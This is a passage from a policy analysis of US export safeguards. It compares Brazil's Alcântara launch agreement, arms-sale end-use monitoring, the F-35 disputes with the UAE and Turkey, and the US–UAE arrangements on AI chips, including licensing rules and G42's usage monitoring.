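The lower house approved the agreement by 329 votes to 86 on 22 October 2019. Deputies rejected opposition amendments that would have loosened the limits on partners and income, according to *Câmara aprova acordo para uso da Base de Alcântara (MA)* (2019) by Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian environmental and indigenous rights group. Any change to the text would have meant new talks with Washington. The Senate approved it on 12 November after almost no debate, and it took effect on 16 December, according to the US State Department's *Nonproliferation* (2019).

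Supporters said that the base would bring investment. They included some deputies from the Communist Party of Brazil, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Alcântara acordo entre EUA e Brasil está sendo votado assista ao vivo* (2019). That party then governed Maranhão, the poor state where the base stands. The revisions helped former doubters justify their support, but the change in circumstances probably mattered more, since Brazil no longer had a national rocket that deputies could believe they were defending, as they could in 2001.

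The longest-lasting opposition was about land. Many of the people around the base are *quilombolas*, members of communities descended mostly from people who escaped slavery, and Brazil's 1988 constitution recognises their right to the land they occupy. The government moved families away in the 1980s to make room for the base, and the communities feared it would move more. "Beyond national sovereignty, what matters to us is human lives," their representative Célia Cristina said in Brasil de Fato's *Projeto que entrega a Base de Alcântara aos EUA pode ser votado* (2019).

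Instituto Socioambiental's *Senado aprova Acordo de Alcântara (MA); projeto vai à sanção presidencial* (2019) reported that an expansion of the base could evict almost 800 families, or about 2,000 people, and described the expansion as part of the agreement. No clause of the treaty enlarges the base. Fear of eviction was still reasonable, because more launch companies would need more room and the treaty gave the communities no protection.

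The quilombola communities later won much of what they wanted from the Brazilian government, which agreed in September 2024 to recognise about 78,000 hectares as quilombola land and to keep the space centre within its existing area. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Brazil had violated the communities' rights. A host government can therefore promise a foreign partner a site while its own citizens have a strong legal claim to the surrounding land.

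### Few launches followed

Brasil de Fato reported that Pontes planned tests at Alcântara for 2021 and expected commercial operations to begin in 2022. But after the ratification, SpaceNews, a trade publication, reported that it was unclear how many American companies wanted to launch from Brazil.

Its caution was justified, as no American company had launched a satellite from Alcântara by the end of 2025. Virgin Orbit, an American company that Brazil selected in 2021, went bankrupt in 2023 before launching anything there. Innospace, a South Korean company, flew a suborbital test from the site in March 2023, but its first attempt to reach orbit failed soon after lift-off in December 2025. The agreement removed a legal obstacle, but customers also wanted good roads, a working port and a reason to leave the launch pads they already used.

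Senator Roberto Rocha of Maranhão, who wrote the committee report, lamented that Brazil had lost 19 years of experience by not approving the first treaty. He may be right that Alcântara would have found more customers in 2001, when several American companies were interested. But judging by the results since 2019, the treaty alone probably would not have produced a large industry.

### New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Australia

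The United States signed safeguards agreements with New Zealand in 2016, the United Kingdom in 2020 and Australia in 2023. All three provide for areas where Americans control access to American hardware, but none met as much resistance as Brazil's agreement. An air force presentation published by Brazil's Câmara dos Deputados listed the agreements with New Zealand, Russia, China, Ukraine and India as evidence that Brazil's was normal.

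Rocket Lab, a company founded in New Zealand that had moved its headquarters to the United States, was already waiting to launch its own small rocket from the Māhia Peninsula. The rocket first flew in 2017 and has since launched dozens of times. New Zealanders could see jobs and engineering work that depended on the agreement, while Brazilians had only forecasts of such benefits. Rocket Lab leased its site from Māori landowners, whereas Brazil had removed families from Alcântara. Critics in New Zealand have mostly objected to launching military satellites.

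The three countries also trusted the United States more. They already shared intelligence with it, and it had not recently tried to stop any of them from building a rocket. Brazil faced the same kind of restricted area after a blocked contract and a demand to cancel the VLS. Early launches are only part of the explanation, because Britain's first orbital attempt, by Virgin Orbit in January 2023, failed without provoking a dispute over sovereignty.

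### A guarded hall of chips

American security conditions could prevent a Gulf host from freely entering a hall of American chips, which would raise the same question of who has authority on the site. Brazil may face that question too, now that the November 2026 rule covers chip exports there. Authority at Alcântara is divided. The land remains Brazilian, Brazil licenses each launch, and American staff pass through Brazilian immigration and customs. But a Brazilian official on ordinary business cannot enter a restricted area without American permission. A host negotiating over a chip hall could ask for at least the 2019 terms, including jointly drawn boundaries and a written right of entry for police and firefighters.

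Guards at an AI chip site would have a different purpose from those at a launch site. Someone who looks at an AI chip learns almost nothing about how to make one. American officials worry more about who uses the chips and where they go, so they may want the host's officials inside to count racks and check records. The nearest equivalent to a rocket's secret design is the model weights stored in the building, which an intruder might copy.

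The restricted area at Alcântara serves one launch at a time, and each new shipment needs American approval, so both governments can reconsider before the next one. A data centre stays for years, so its restricted area would be effectively permanent. The data centre can also serve local hospitals, banks and ministries, and a local court might order the operator to hand over data stored inside.

This makes one clause of the Alcântara agreement much harder to copy. If the United States revokes a licence, Brazil must not object and must help return the hardware. That would cancel a rocket launch, but a similar clause for a data centre would require the host government to help dismantle a service its own citizens were using.

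## Arms sales and end-use promises

The record of foreign governments accepting American conditions on equipment they own is longer for arms sales than for rocket launches. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 and the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 govern the arms trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2023), a briefing for Congress. The two laws give foreign buyers two ways to buy American arms.

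In a *foreign military sale*, the United States and a foreign government contract with each other. The Pentagon usually buys the weapon from the manufacturer and resells it to the foreign government, which promises to use it only for purposes such as self-defence, to let American officials check on it, and not to transfer it without American consent. The United States also holds this right of consent in nuclear trade. The American promise to deliver is looser, because the law requires the contract to let the United States cancel "under unusual and compelling circumstances" if its national interest requires.

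In a *direct commercial sale*, an American company sells to a foreign defence ministry or private firm under a State Department licence, and the US government is not a party to the contract. Chip exports mostly follow this pattern.

### A certificate the host government may have to sign

An American seller of *significant military equipment*, the more dangerous part of the US weapons list, must attach a non-transfer and use certificate (form DSP-83) to its licence application (eCFR). The seller, the foreign recipient and the foreign end user all sign it. The foreign parties need the State Department's written approval before they resell the equipment or send it to another country (FindLaw).

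If the end user is not a government, the State Department can also withhold the licence until the host government signs. When companies agree to share classified technology, the State Department's rules (2023) normally require the government's signature, though the government may give the same assurances in a diplomatic note instead.

This is the closest legal model for a company's chip purchase backed by its government. It needs no treaty or vote, and officials can choose to ask for the government's signature only when a case is risky.

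The foreign government certifies only that it will not authorise a re-export or resale without American approval. That should stop a ministry from approving a shipment on its own, but it does not oblige anyone to look for smugglers. It also does not cover remote access, which hardly matters for a missile. A version for chips would need clauses on smuggling and remote access, and probably one on the state's own access to the machines.

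According to the State Department's *Instructions for DSP-83* (2005), the foreign signatories send the form to Washington through the American applicant. The supercomputer rules kept the ministry's certificate from passing through the exporter, which seems wiser when the exporter badly wants the order.

### What the monitors find

American law has required end-use monitoring of both government and commercial arms sales since 1996. The Pentagon's programme for government sales, Golden Sentry, concentrates on the most sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices. Officials visit the storerooms and compare serial numbers with their records. They check ordinary equipment mostly during visits made for other reasons. The State Department's programme for commercial sales, Blue Lantern, investigates some buyers before the department issues a licence and some goods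 after delivery. It makes a few hundred checks a year, compared with tens of thousands of licences, and chooses cases that look suspicious.

Auditors have found gaps in both programmes. GAO reported in 2011 that Gulf states were buying similar night-vision devices by both routes and that the two departments monitored them differently, so how closely a device was monitored depended partly on how it was bought.

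In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion in highly sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine, or 59%. The inspector general had not investigated diversion, so the overdue inventories were not evidence of theft. Counting missiles is also especially difficult in a war zone.

A host can also obstruct the checks without refusing them. GAO found in 2016 that Egypt's slow and incomplete answers had limited American efforts to verify some equipment, including night-vision devices and riot-control items.

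Even a perfect inventory shows only that the recipient still has the equipment. In 2018 Guatemalan forces drove US-donated jeeps past the US embassy in an apparent attempt at intimidation. An inventory would have found no problem, because the jeeps were still in Guatemalan hands, as they were supposed to be. After reviewing such cases in 2022, GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance about how recipients used the equipment.

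### Notice to Congress

The president must also notify Congress of large sales by either route. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives the sale values that require notification and how long the administration must then wait.

| Buyer | Wait | Major defence equipment | Other defence goods and services | Design and construction (government sales only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
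| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| All others | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million |

The $14 million and $50 million thresholds date from 1981. Inflation has since cut their real value by more than two-thirds, so they now cover much smaller sales. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, has opposed a bill that would send fewer sales to Congress, arguing that it would weaken accountability.

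Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) counts about 300 such resolutions in fifty years, none of which has blocked a sale. The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The Trump administration did so for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2019, and again for several sales to the UAE in March 2026.

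Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department normally tells the foreign affairs committees about a planned sale in confidence 20 to 40 days before that notice, and generally waits if a senior member objects. Strong opposition can also change what is sold. In 1986 both houses voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed their resolution but dropped the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the sale, and the Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

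The arms thresholds would be very low if they applied to chips. Bank of America's estimates for a Saudi order imply a price of $35,000 to $39,000 a chip, so an order of 360 to 400 chips, enough to fill five or six racks, would reach the $14 million threshold. At those prices, the 300,000 chips approved for Qatar in November 2026 would cost more than $10 billion, yet Congress had no waiting period to consider them.

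### The AI OVERWATCH Act

A bill to bring arms-sale review to some chip exports was close to passing in early December 2026. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, and the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January. The administration had just opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, describes how the committee's version would treat chips of different power:

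- For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could pass a joint resolution to block it.
- For stronger chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models, the department would have to refuse the licence. The president would have no emergency waiver.

These rules cover only "countries of concern", which are China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and any other country under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state designates. Arms sales go to Congress even when the buyer is Britain or Japan, but under the bill a chip deal with Qatar, the UAE or Israel would not. The bill therefore uses an arms-control procedure without applying it to the friendly governments that are signing the largest chip agreements.

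The committee's version would loosen the rules for those countries. Trusted American cloud companies could send chips to their own sites there without some of the usual licences, provided they kept ownership and control.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version in April. It would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports to these countries did not reduce the supply to American customers, according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by FDD Action, which lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy. Some AI developers also favour restrictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

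David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, agreed with a post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. He argued that Chinese companies running on American chips would remain dependent on the United States, and that without those chips they would help build up Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed the bill. In July, Beijing objected that the chip measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

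Khawam thinks the bill copies the less useful half of arms-sale review. The private consultation depends on goodwill, and an administration that dislikes the law has little reason to show any. That seems right. He would also prefer review to an outright ban for the strongest chips, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. But after some 300 failed resolutions, supporters of a ban can fairly doubt that review would stop a determined president.

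Negotiators put the act into the annual defence bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the momentum to a hearing days earlier, where senators questioned Huang about chips being diverted to China. The year before, Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

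The final text would ban Blackwell-class sales to the countries of concern for at least 18 months, while the House committee had wanted at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). It keeps the 30-day window for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Businesses would also have to track their chips to combat smuggling, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), which was written before the House had voted. The tracking requirement could affect hosts more than the rest of the package, because it would apply an American rule inside data centres in friendly countries.

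### The F-35s that Abu Dhabi turned down

In November 2020, the Trump administration offered the UAE up to 50 F-35s, the most advanced fighter the United States exports. The UAE had established relations with Israel two months earlier. The aircraft and their support accounted for $10.4 billion of a package worth about $23 billion, which also included drones and munitions. On 9 December, the Senate voted 49 to 47 against taking up a resolution to block the jets. The UAE signed the deal on 20 January 2021, in the last hours of Trump's first term. President Biden's officials reviewed the sale and decided in April to go ahead.

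The two governments still had to settle the conditions. American officials worried that China could spy on the aircraft through Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for the UAE's mobile networks. They wanted safeguards against this and limits on how the UAE used the jets. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, cost and "sovereign operational restrictions". Neither government published the restrictions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were unusually harsh or standard for F-35 buyers.

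Earlier that month, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France for about €14 billion. The French talks had gone on for more than a decade, and Emirati officers presented the Rafale as a successor to their older Mirages, though the timing made it look like a replacement for the F-35. The Rafale is an excellent aircraft but lacks the F-35's stealth.

The UAE avoided the restrictions by refusing and remained free to buy from Huawei, but it still had no F-35s at the end of 2025. The refusal did little lasting damage to its relationship with the United States, since Washington went on selling it other weapons and later approved large numbers of AI chips.

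### Turkey's removal from the programme

Turkey had a much stronger position on paper. It joined the F-35 programme as a development partner in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft, and had factories making more than 900 of their parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, after years of failing to agree terms for the American Patriot. The US government feared that the S-400's radar would help Russia learn to detect the F-35.

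The first parts of Turkey's Russian S-400 air-defence system arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, and its pilots had been training in the United States on some of its jets. It protested that the expulsion was unfair and contrary to the spirit of the alliance, but had no effective way to contest the decision. Turkish factories made parts for the F-35, but this gave Turkey less protection than it might have hoped. The Pentagon spent more than $500 million on moving the work elsewhere and kept buying some Turkish parts in the meantime.

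Turkey lost the F-35 because it bought Russia's S-400 air defence system, not because it had leaked or misused any F-35 equipment. A host government could likewise keep every promise about its American chips and still lose the next delivery because it bought a Chinese telephone network or a Russian missile, unless its agreement limits the reasons for which the United States can stop supply.

### Bargaining with another supplier available

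Having another supplier made it easier for the UAE to abandon the deal, but the United States did not visibly soften its terms. A buyer probably needs a close substitute to win concessions. India reportedly won concessions over its weather computer while it had a Japanese alternative. France could offer the UAE a good fighter, but not a stealth one, so the United States had less reason to concede.

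How much the supplier government wants the buyer's friendship also matters. India ordered the S-400 in 2018 for more than $5 billion, and by the end of 2025 Washington had not sanctioned India, although it had sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency in 2020. India had no place in the F-35 programme to lose, and American officials wanted its help against China.

On this evidence, a chip buyer is in a weaker position than the UAE was in 2021. FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, but even a much smaller gap would leave a buyer with a poor substitute. A government that rejects the American conditions can build a data centre with Chinese chips, if China has any to spare, but it would need several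 times as many chips, and more electricity, to do the same work.

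## The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) turned down American conditions on the F-35 in 2021, but it has accepted a long series of conditions on AI chips. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment to work with Microsoft. Since July 2026, G42, the Emirati government and eight American companies have been able to receive the most advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, although G42's permission expires in April 2027.

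G42 is close to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. A promise from G42 therefore has the support of people who run much of the government, but does not legally bind the state.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat for Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, helped broker the deal. She said of emerging technology that "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp", according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024).

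The safeguards are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between Microsoft and G42. The companies consulted both governments, and each gave security assurances to its own, but no agreement between the two states governed the technology, according to *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. The text is not public, but Microsoft later said it covered cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers.

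Under its agreement with Microsoft, G42 had to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training AI models with it. Microsoft could audit G42's use, and G42 promised to ask before sharing the technology with others, according to New York Times reporting summarised in CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries.

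Arbitration abroad avoids the risk that a local court would favour a state-backed firm. But only Microsoft could use this remedy. It owned part of G42 and expected to recover much of its investment from G42's cloud bills, so it had little commercial reason to punish G42, except that Microsoft could have lost its own export licences over a breach.

Members of Congress objected that two companies had negotiated the terms in private. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Congress had not received a full briefing and that he feared Chinese espionage in the UAE. The House China Select Committee wanted an official intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead.

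The Commerce Department approved a licence in September 2024 for a Microsoft-operated site. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that Microsoft had to keep out anyone from a country under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Entity List and anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China. People from the embargoed countries also could not use the chips to train models. The licence therefore controlled use as well as physical access, two years before the general rule on remote access.

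### What G42 gave up

G42 sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and removed Huawei's equipment from its data centres. The fullest account is CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by Washington researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024 on a trip the UAE embassy helped arrange. A G42 representative told them the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost a lot of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

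G42 seems to have really removed the Chinese equipment, but selling its Chinese shares changed less than it appeared to. CSIS cites a Bloomberg report that the investments went to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, as he does G42. CSIS also found it odd that China, which had retaliated against other countries for similar decisions, had not complained publicly about the discarded hardware. CSIS wondered whether the two governments had a quiet understanding, but that is speculation, and China may simply have wanted to protect a large trading relationship.

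Other Emirati companies kept their Chinese partners. In February 2024 the state-owned telecoms company e& signed an agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. In 2021 e& owned 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. An Emirati official told CSIS that the UAE had to decouple from China "in that isolated part of our economy". Removing Huawei from one company's data centres was a much smaller demand than removing it from the national telephone network, where its presence had worried American officials in the F-35 talks.

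### The five-gigawatt campus

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and published a text only a few paragraphs long. Under the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States agrees to facilitate a one-gigawatt AI data centre within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which must meet "robust US security standards". The governments would also set up a working group within 30 days and make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The text does not specify the number of chips or mention inspections or how to settle a dispute.

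According to G42 (2025), the first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank for use by OpenAI, an American company.

The usual figure for the whole agreement is 500,000 advanced chips, but sources differ on whether this is a total or an annual limit. The House Oversight Democrats (2026), in a letter to the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, treat it as the total that Trump approved. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* gives it as an annual limit, as did press reports in 2025, which also said that a fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. An annual limit fits the five-gigawatt campus better. At the 2.25 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip implied by Israel's plans, 500,000 chips would need 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts, so filling the campus would take three or four years of deliveries.

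On that reading, G42 could own 100,000 chips after one year and in the third year pass 200,000, the threshold in the withdrawn 2026 draft rule. The two governments negotiated before the first chip arrived.

### Six months without a licence

The framework did not itself permit any exports. Microsoft received the first licences of Trump's second term in September 2025, and G42 did not receive any until 19 November. Smith had called Microsoft's approval a "first step" that could lead to approvals for other American companies and possibly for G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025).

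Microsoft's licences were for GB300 chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older model. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under licences from the Biden administration. One GB300 equals about twelve A100s by total processing performance, so the new licences covered only around 5,000 chips.

The November approval was about seven times as large. G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At the prices in Bank of America's estimate for Saudi Arabia, each company's allowance would cost $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion. That allowance has more than two and a half times the processing performance of the basic quota that Biden's framework would have given the whole UAE.

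The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements when it announced the approvals. So the United States set the quantity before it had finished working out the safeguards, or at least explaining them to the buyers.

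The Emirati ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, a year after the framework. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* forecasts the campus's first 500 megawatts for 2026, up from the 200 megawatts planned in the ambassador's original statement.

### A dollar at home for a dollar in America

Investment probably explains part of the delay. In May 2025 the White House said the UAE would fund data centres in the United States to match the capacity of its own. Press reports that autumn described a stricter financial term, one dollar invested in the United States for each dollar spent in the UAE. In an interview that the embassy quotes, Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, also said Gulf states would "reinvest dollar for dollar" in American construction. Neither term appears in the published framework.

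Matching by capacity and matching by dollars can require different amounts of spending. If land, labour and electrical equipment cost more in the United States, a gigawatt there costs more than one in Abu Dhabi, and a dollar-for-dollar rule would let the UAE build less capacity there than it had at home. Either rule would be expensive. At the $50 billion to $67 billion per gigawatt implied by Israel's plan, matching the full campus would cost $250 billion to $330 billion, about a fifth of the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge.

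It is also unclear which investments count. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that G42 and Mubadala helped to found, became one of the first funders of OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States in January 2025, four months before the framework. If officials count that money, the UAE had met part of the term before agreeing to it. Buying shares in an existing data centre would fit the word "invest" but add no computing capacity. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether the UAE has met its obligation, and Washington can more easily say that it has not.

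*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) linked the November approvals to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories. The Commerce Department's announcement mentioned only security conditions. The framework does promise the UAE faster handling of its investments, and funds such as MGX may well have wanted to buy American AI assets anyway.

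### Letting Washington see who uses the chips

The UAE promised in May 2025 that organisations buying controlled American technology would follow a set of rules called the Regulated Technology Environment. The rules cover physical and computer security and include regular audits, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. At a meeting on 26 March 2026, the two governments' working group described G42's version as already operational. The United States repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access" to chips, "with demonstrable security compliance", Bloomberg reported in *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

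G42 is also testing what it calls a common operating picture, a shared monitoring system that would let American officials check who is using its clusters. The system is meant to use cryptography to verify each user's identity and record every job and token (a small unit of text that a language model processes). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system in Congress in February as a possible voluntary model for large companies, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026).

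Such records could reveal remote misuse, which inspectors cannot detect by counting chips. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the records, but someone still has to investigate whether a customer with a Dubai address is acting for a Chinese company. The system would also reveal a great deal about legitimate customers. An Emirati ministry might reasonably ask how much American officials could learn about its work from the records, and the public descriptions do not explain this.

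### The rule of 10 July 2026

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, made the largest change. It moved the UAE from Country Group D to Group A:5, which contains NATO members and other allies. Leaving Group D would normally have freed chip buyers in the UAE from the licence requirement, like those in Japan or India, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE except for buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

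The rule also gives some buyers access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets them receive certain military, space and dual-use goods without individual licences.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
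| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Covers chips and servers for the UAE |
| Other companies | Licence needed | No | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The secretary of commerce decides on new names within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Emirati government has no part in the decision under the rule, even when the applicant is Emirati. Under the 2024 data centre scheme, by contrast, a company's government had to vouch for it before BIS would approve it. By 2026 BIS had accepted the UAE's general assurances and was choosing the companies itself.

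"Licence-free" also overstates the change. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, and the separate bans on sanctioned parties and on certain uses, such as some weapons programmes, still apply. Exporters must still check customers and keep records, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises. For the other goods, Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that the rule widens the exceptions to licensing but leaves the licence requirements in place.

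BIS expected the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single chip licence can cover billions of dollars of equipment. For the companies on the list, the rule removes a licensing decision that could delay a half-built data centre for months.

G42 and Core42 must apply again to stay on the list if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define that phrase. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks.

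### What earned the change

BIS gave several reasons for trusting the UAE. The country had built a system for controlling trade in sensitive goods and worked with an American export control officer stationed there. It was also the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and, according to BIS, the source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Varghese reported in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, presented the rule as recognition of the country's export controls.

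Military cooperation probably explains the timing better. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. In the rule, BIS credits the UAE with "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, but does not explain what that role was. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began, according to TNW. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran.

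Judged on export controls alone, the UAE's new status is unusual. It is the only country in Group A:5 that does not belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group. Emirati officials complained to the CSIS researchers in 2024 about their country's classification. The war seems to have made the promotion urgent, and it was defensible because the UAE had already removed Chinese equipment and accepted audits by the time the war began.

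Democrats in Congress suspect another motive. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX also used the business's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. The House Democrats had asked for an investigation in February. Helberg denied a connection, saying that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. No investigation has found misconduct. The suspicion is harder to dispel because the terms are unpublished, so nobody outside the governments can compare what the UAE received with what it promised.

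### China, and computing power abroad

Critics of the July rule feared that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. The remote access rule of November 2026 partly addresses this concern, because it covers computing for Chinese companies even in data centres whose owners needed no licence to buy the chips. A Chinese company could still use an Emirati intermediary, which the monitoring system would have to detect.

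China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with non-oil trade of $82 billion in 2023 by the UAE's own estimate. CSIS warned that the UAE might be hedging between the United States and China. Ambassador Al Otaiba replies, "We are not hedging." His statement is credible for G42, which would lose its main business if the United States cut it off, but less so for companies like e& that have little need for advanced chips.

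Another objection concerns how the Emirati state itself might use the chips. CSIS says that DarkMatter, a state-linked firm, monitored journalists and activists, and that G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it after a 2019 scandal. The 2024 licence conditions and the public accounts of the monitoring system focus on China and other outsiders. The July rule allowed the Emirati armed forces and other government agencies to receive chips without a licence. If Washington objected to how the UAE's security services used the chips, it would have no obvious procedure short of removing those agencies from the list.

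Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee say in a critique that ending Biden's quotas would let the UAE build some of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers. If such machines become decisive for military or economic power, the United States may regret placing them in a country it does not govern. Supporters answer that American companies will run much of the capacity and that the Gulf has energy and money and can build quickly. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November approvals as a useful regulatory precedent. The supporters' argument is strong while chips are the scarce input and the United States decides where they go, but it is weaker if the chips are already in Abu Dhabi when a disagreement begins.

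In 2024 Smith said that nobody could yet encrypt model weights while a model was running. He proposed a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area inside the data centre with restricted entry. CSIS visited a G42 site and found no evidence against the companies' claim that the site's security matched normal American commercial standards. But it doubted that such standards in either country would be enough to stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

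### Drones over the data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. Customers lost cloud services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. Iran has also threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, according to TNW.

A data centre company can hire guards and build thicker walls, but air defence falls to the UAE, as it would for an oil terminal, because the published framework does not give either government a special duty to protect the campus. The UAE's most capable interceptors, Patriot and THAAD, are American, so it depends on the United States for the missiles that protect the chips as well as for the chips themselves. American forces based in the country may also help, but the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner does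 not oblige the United States to defend it, as a treaty alliance would.

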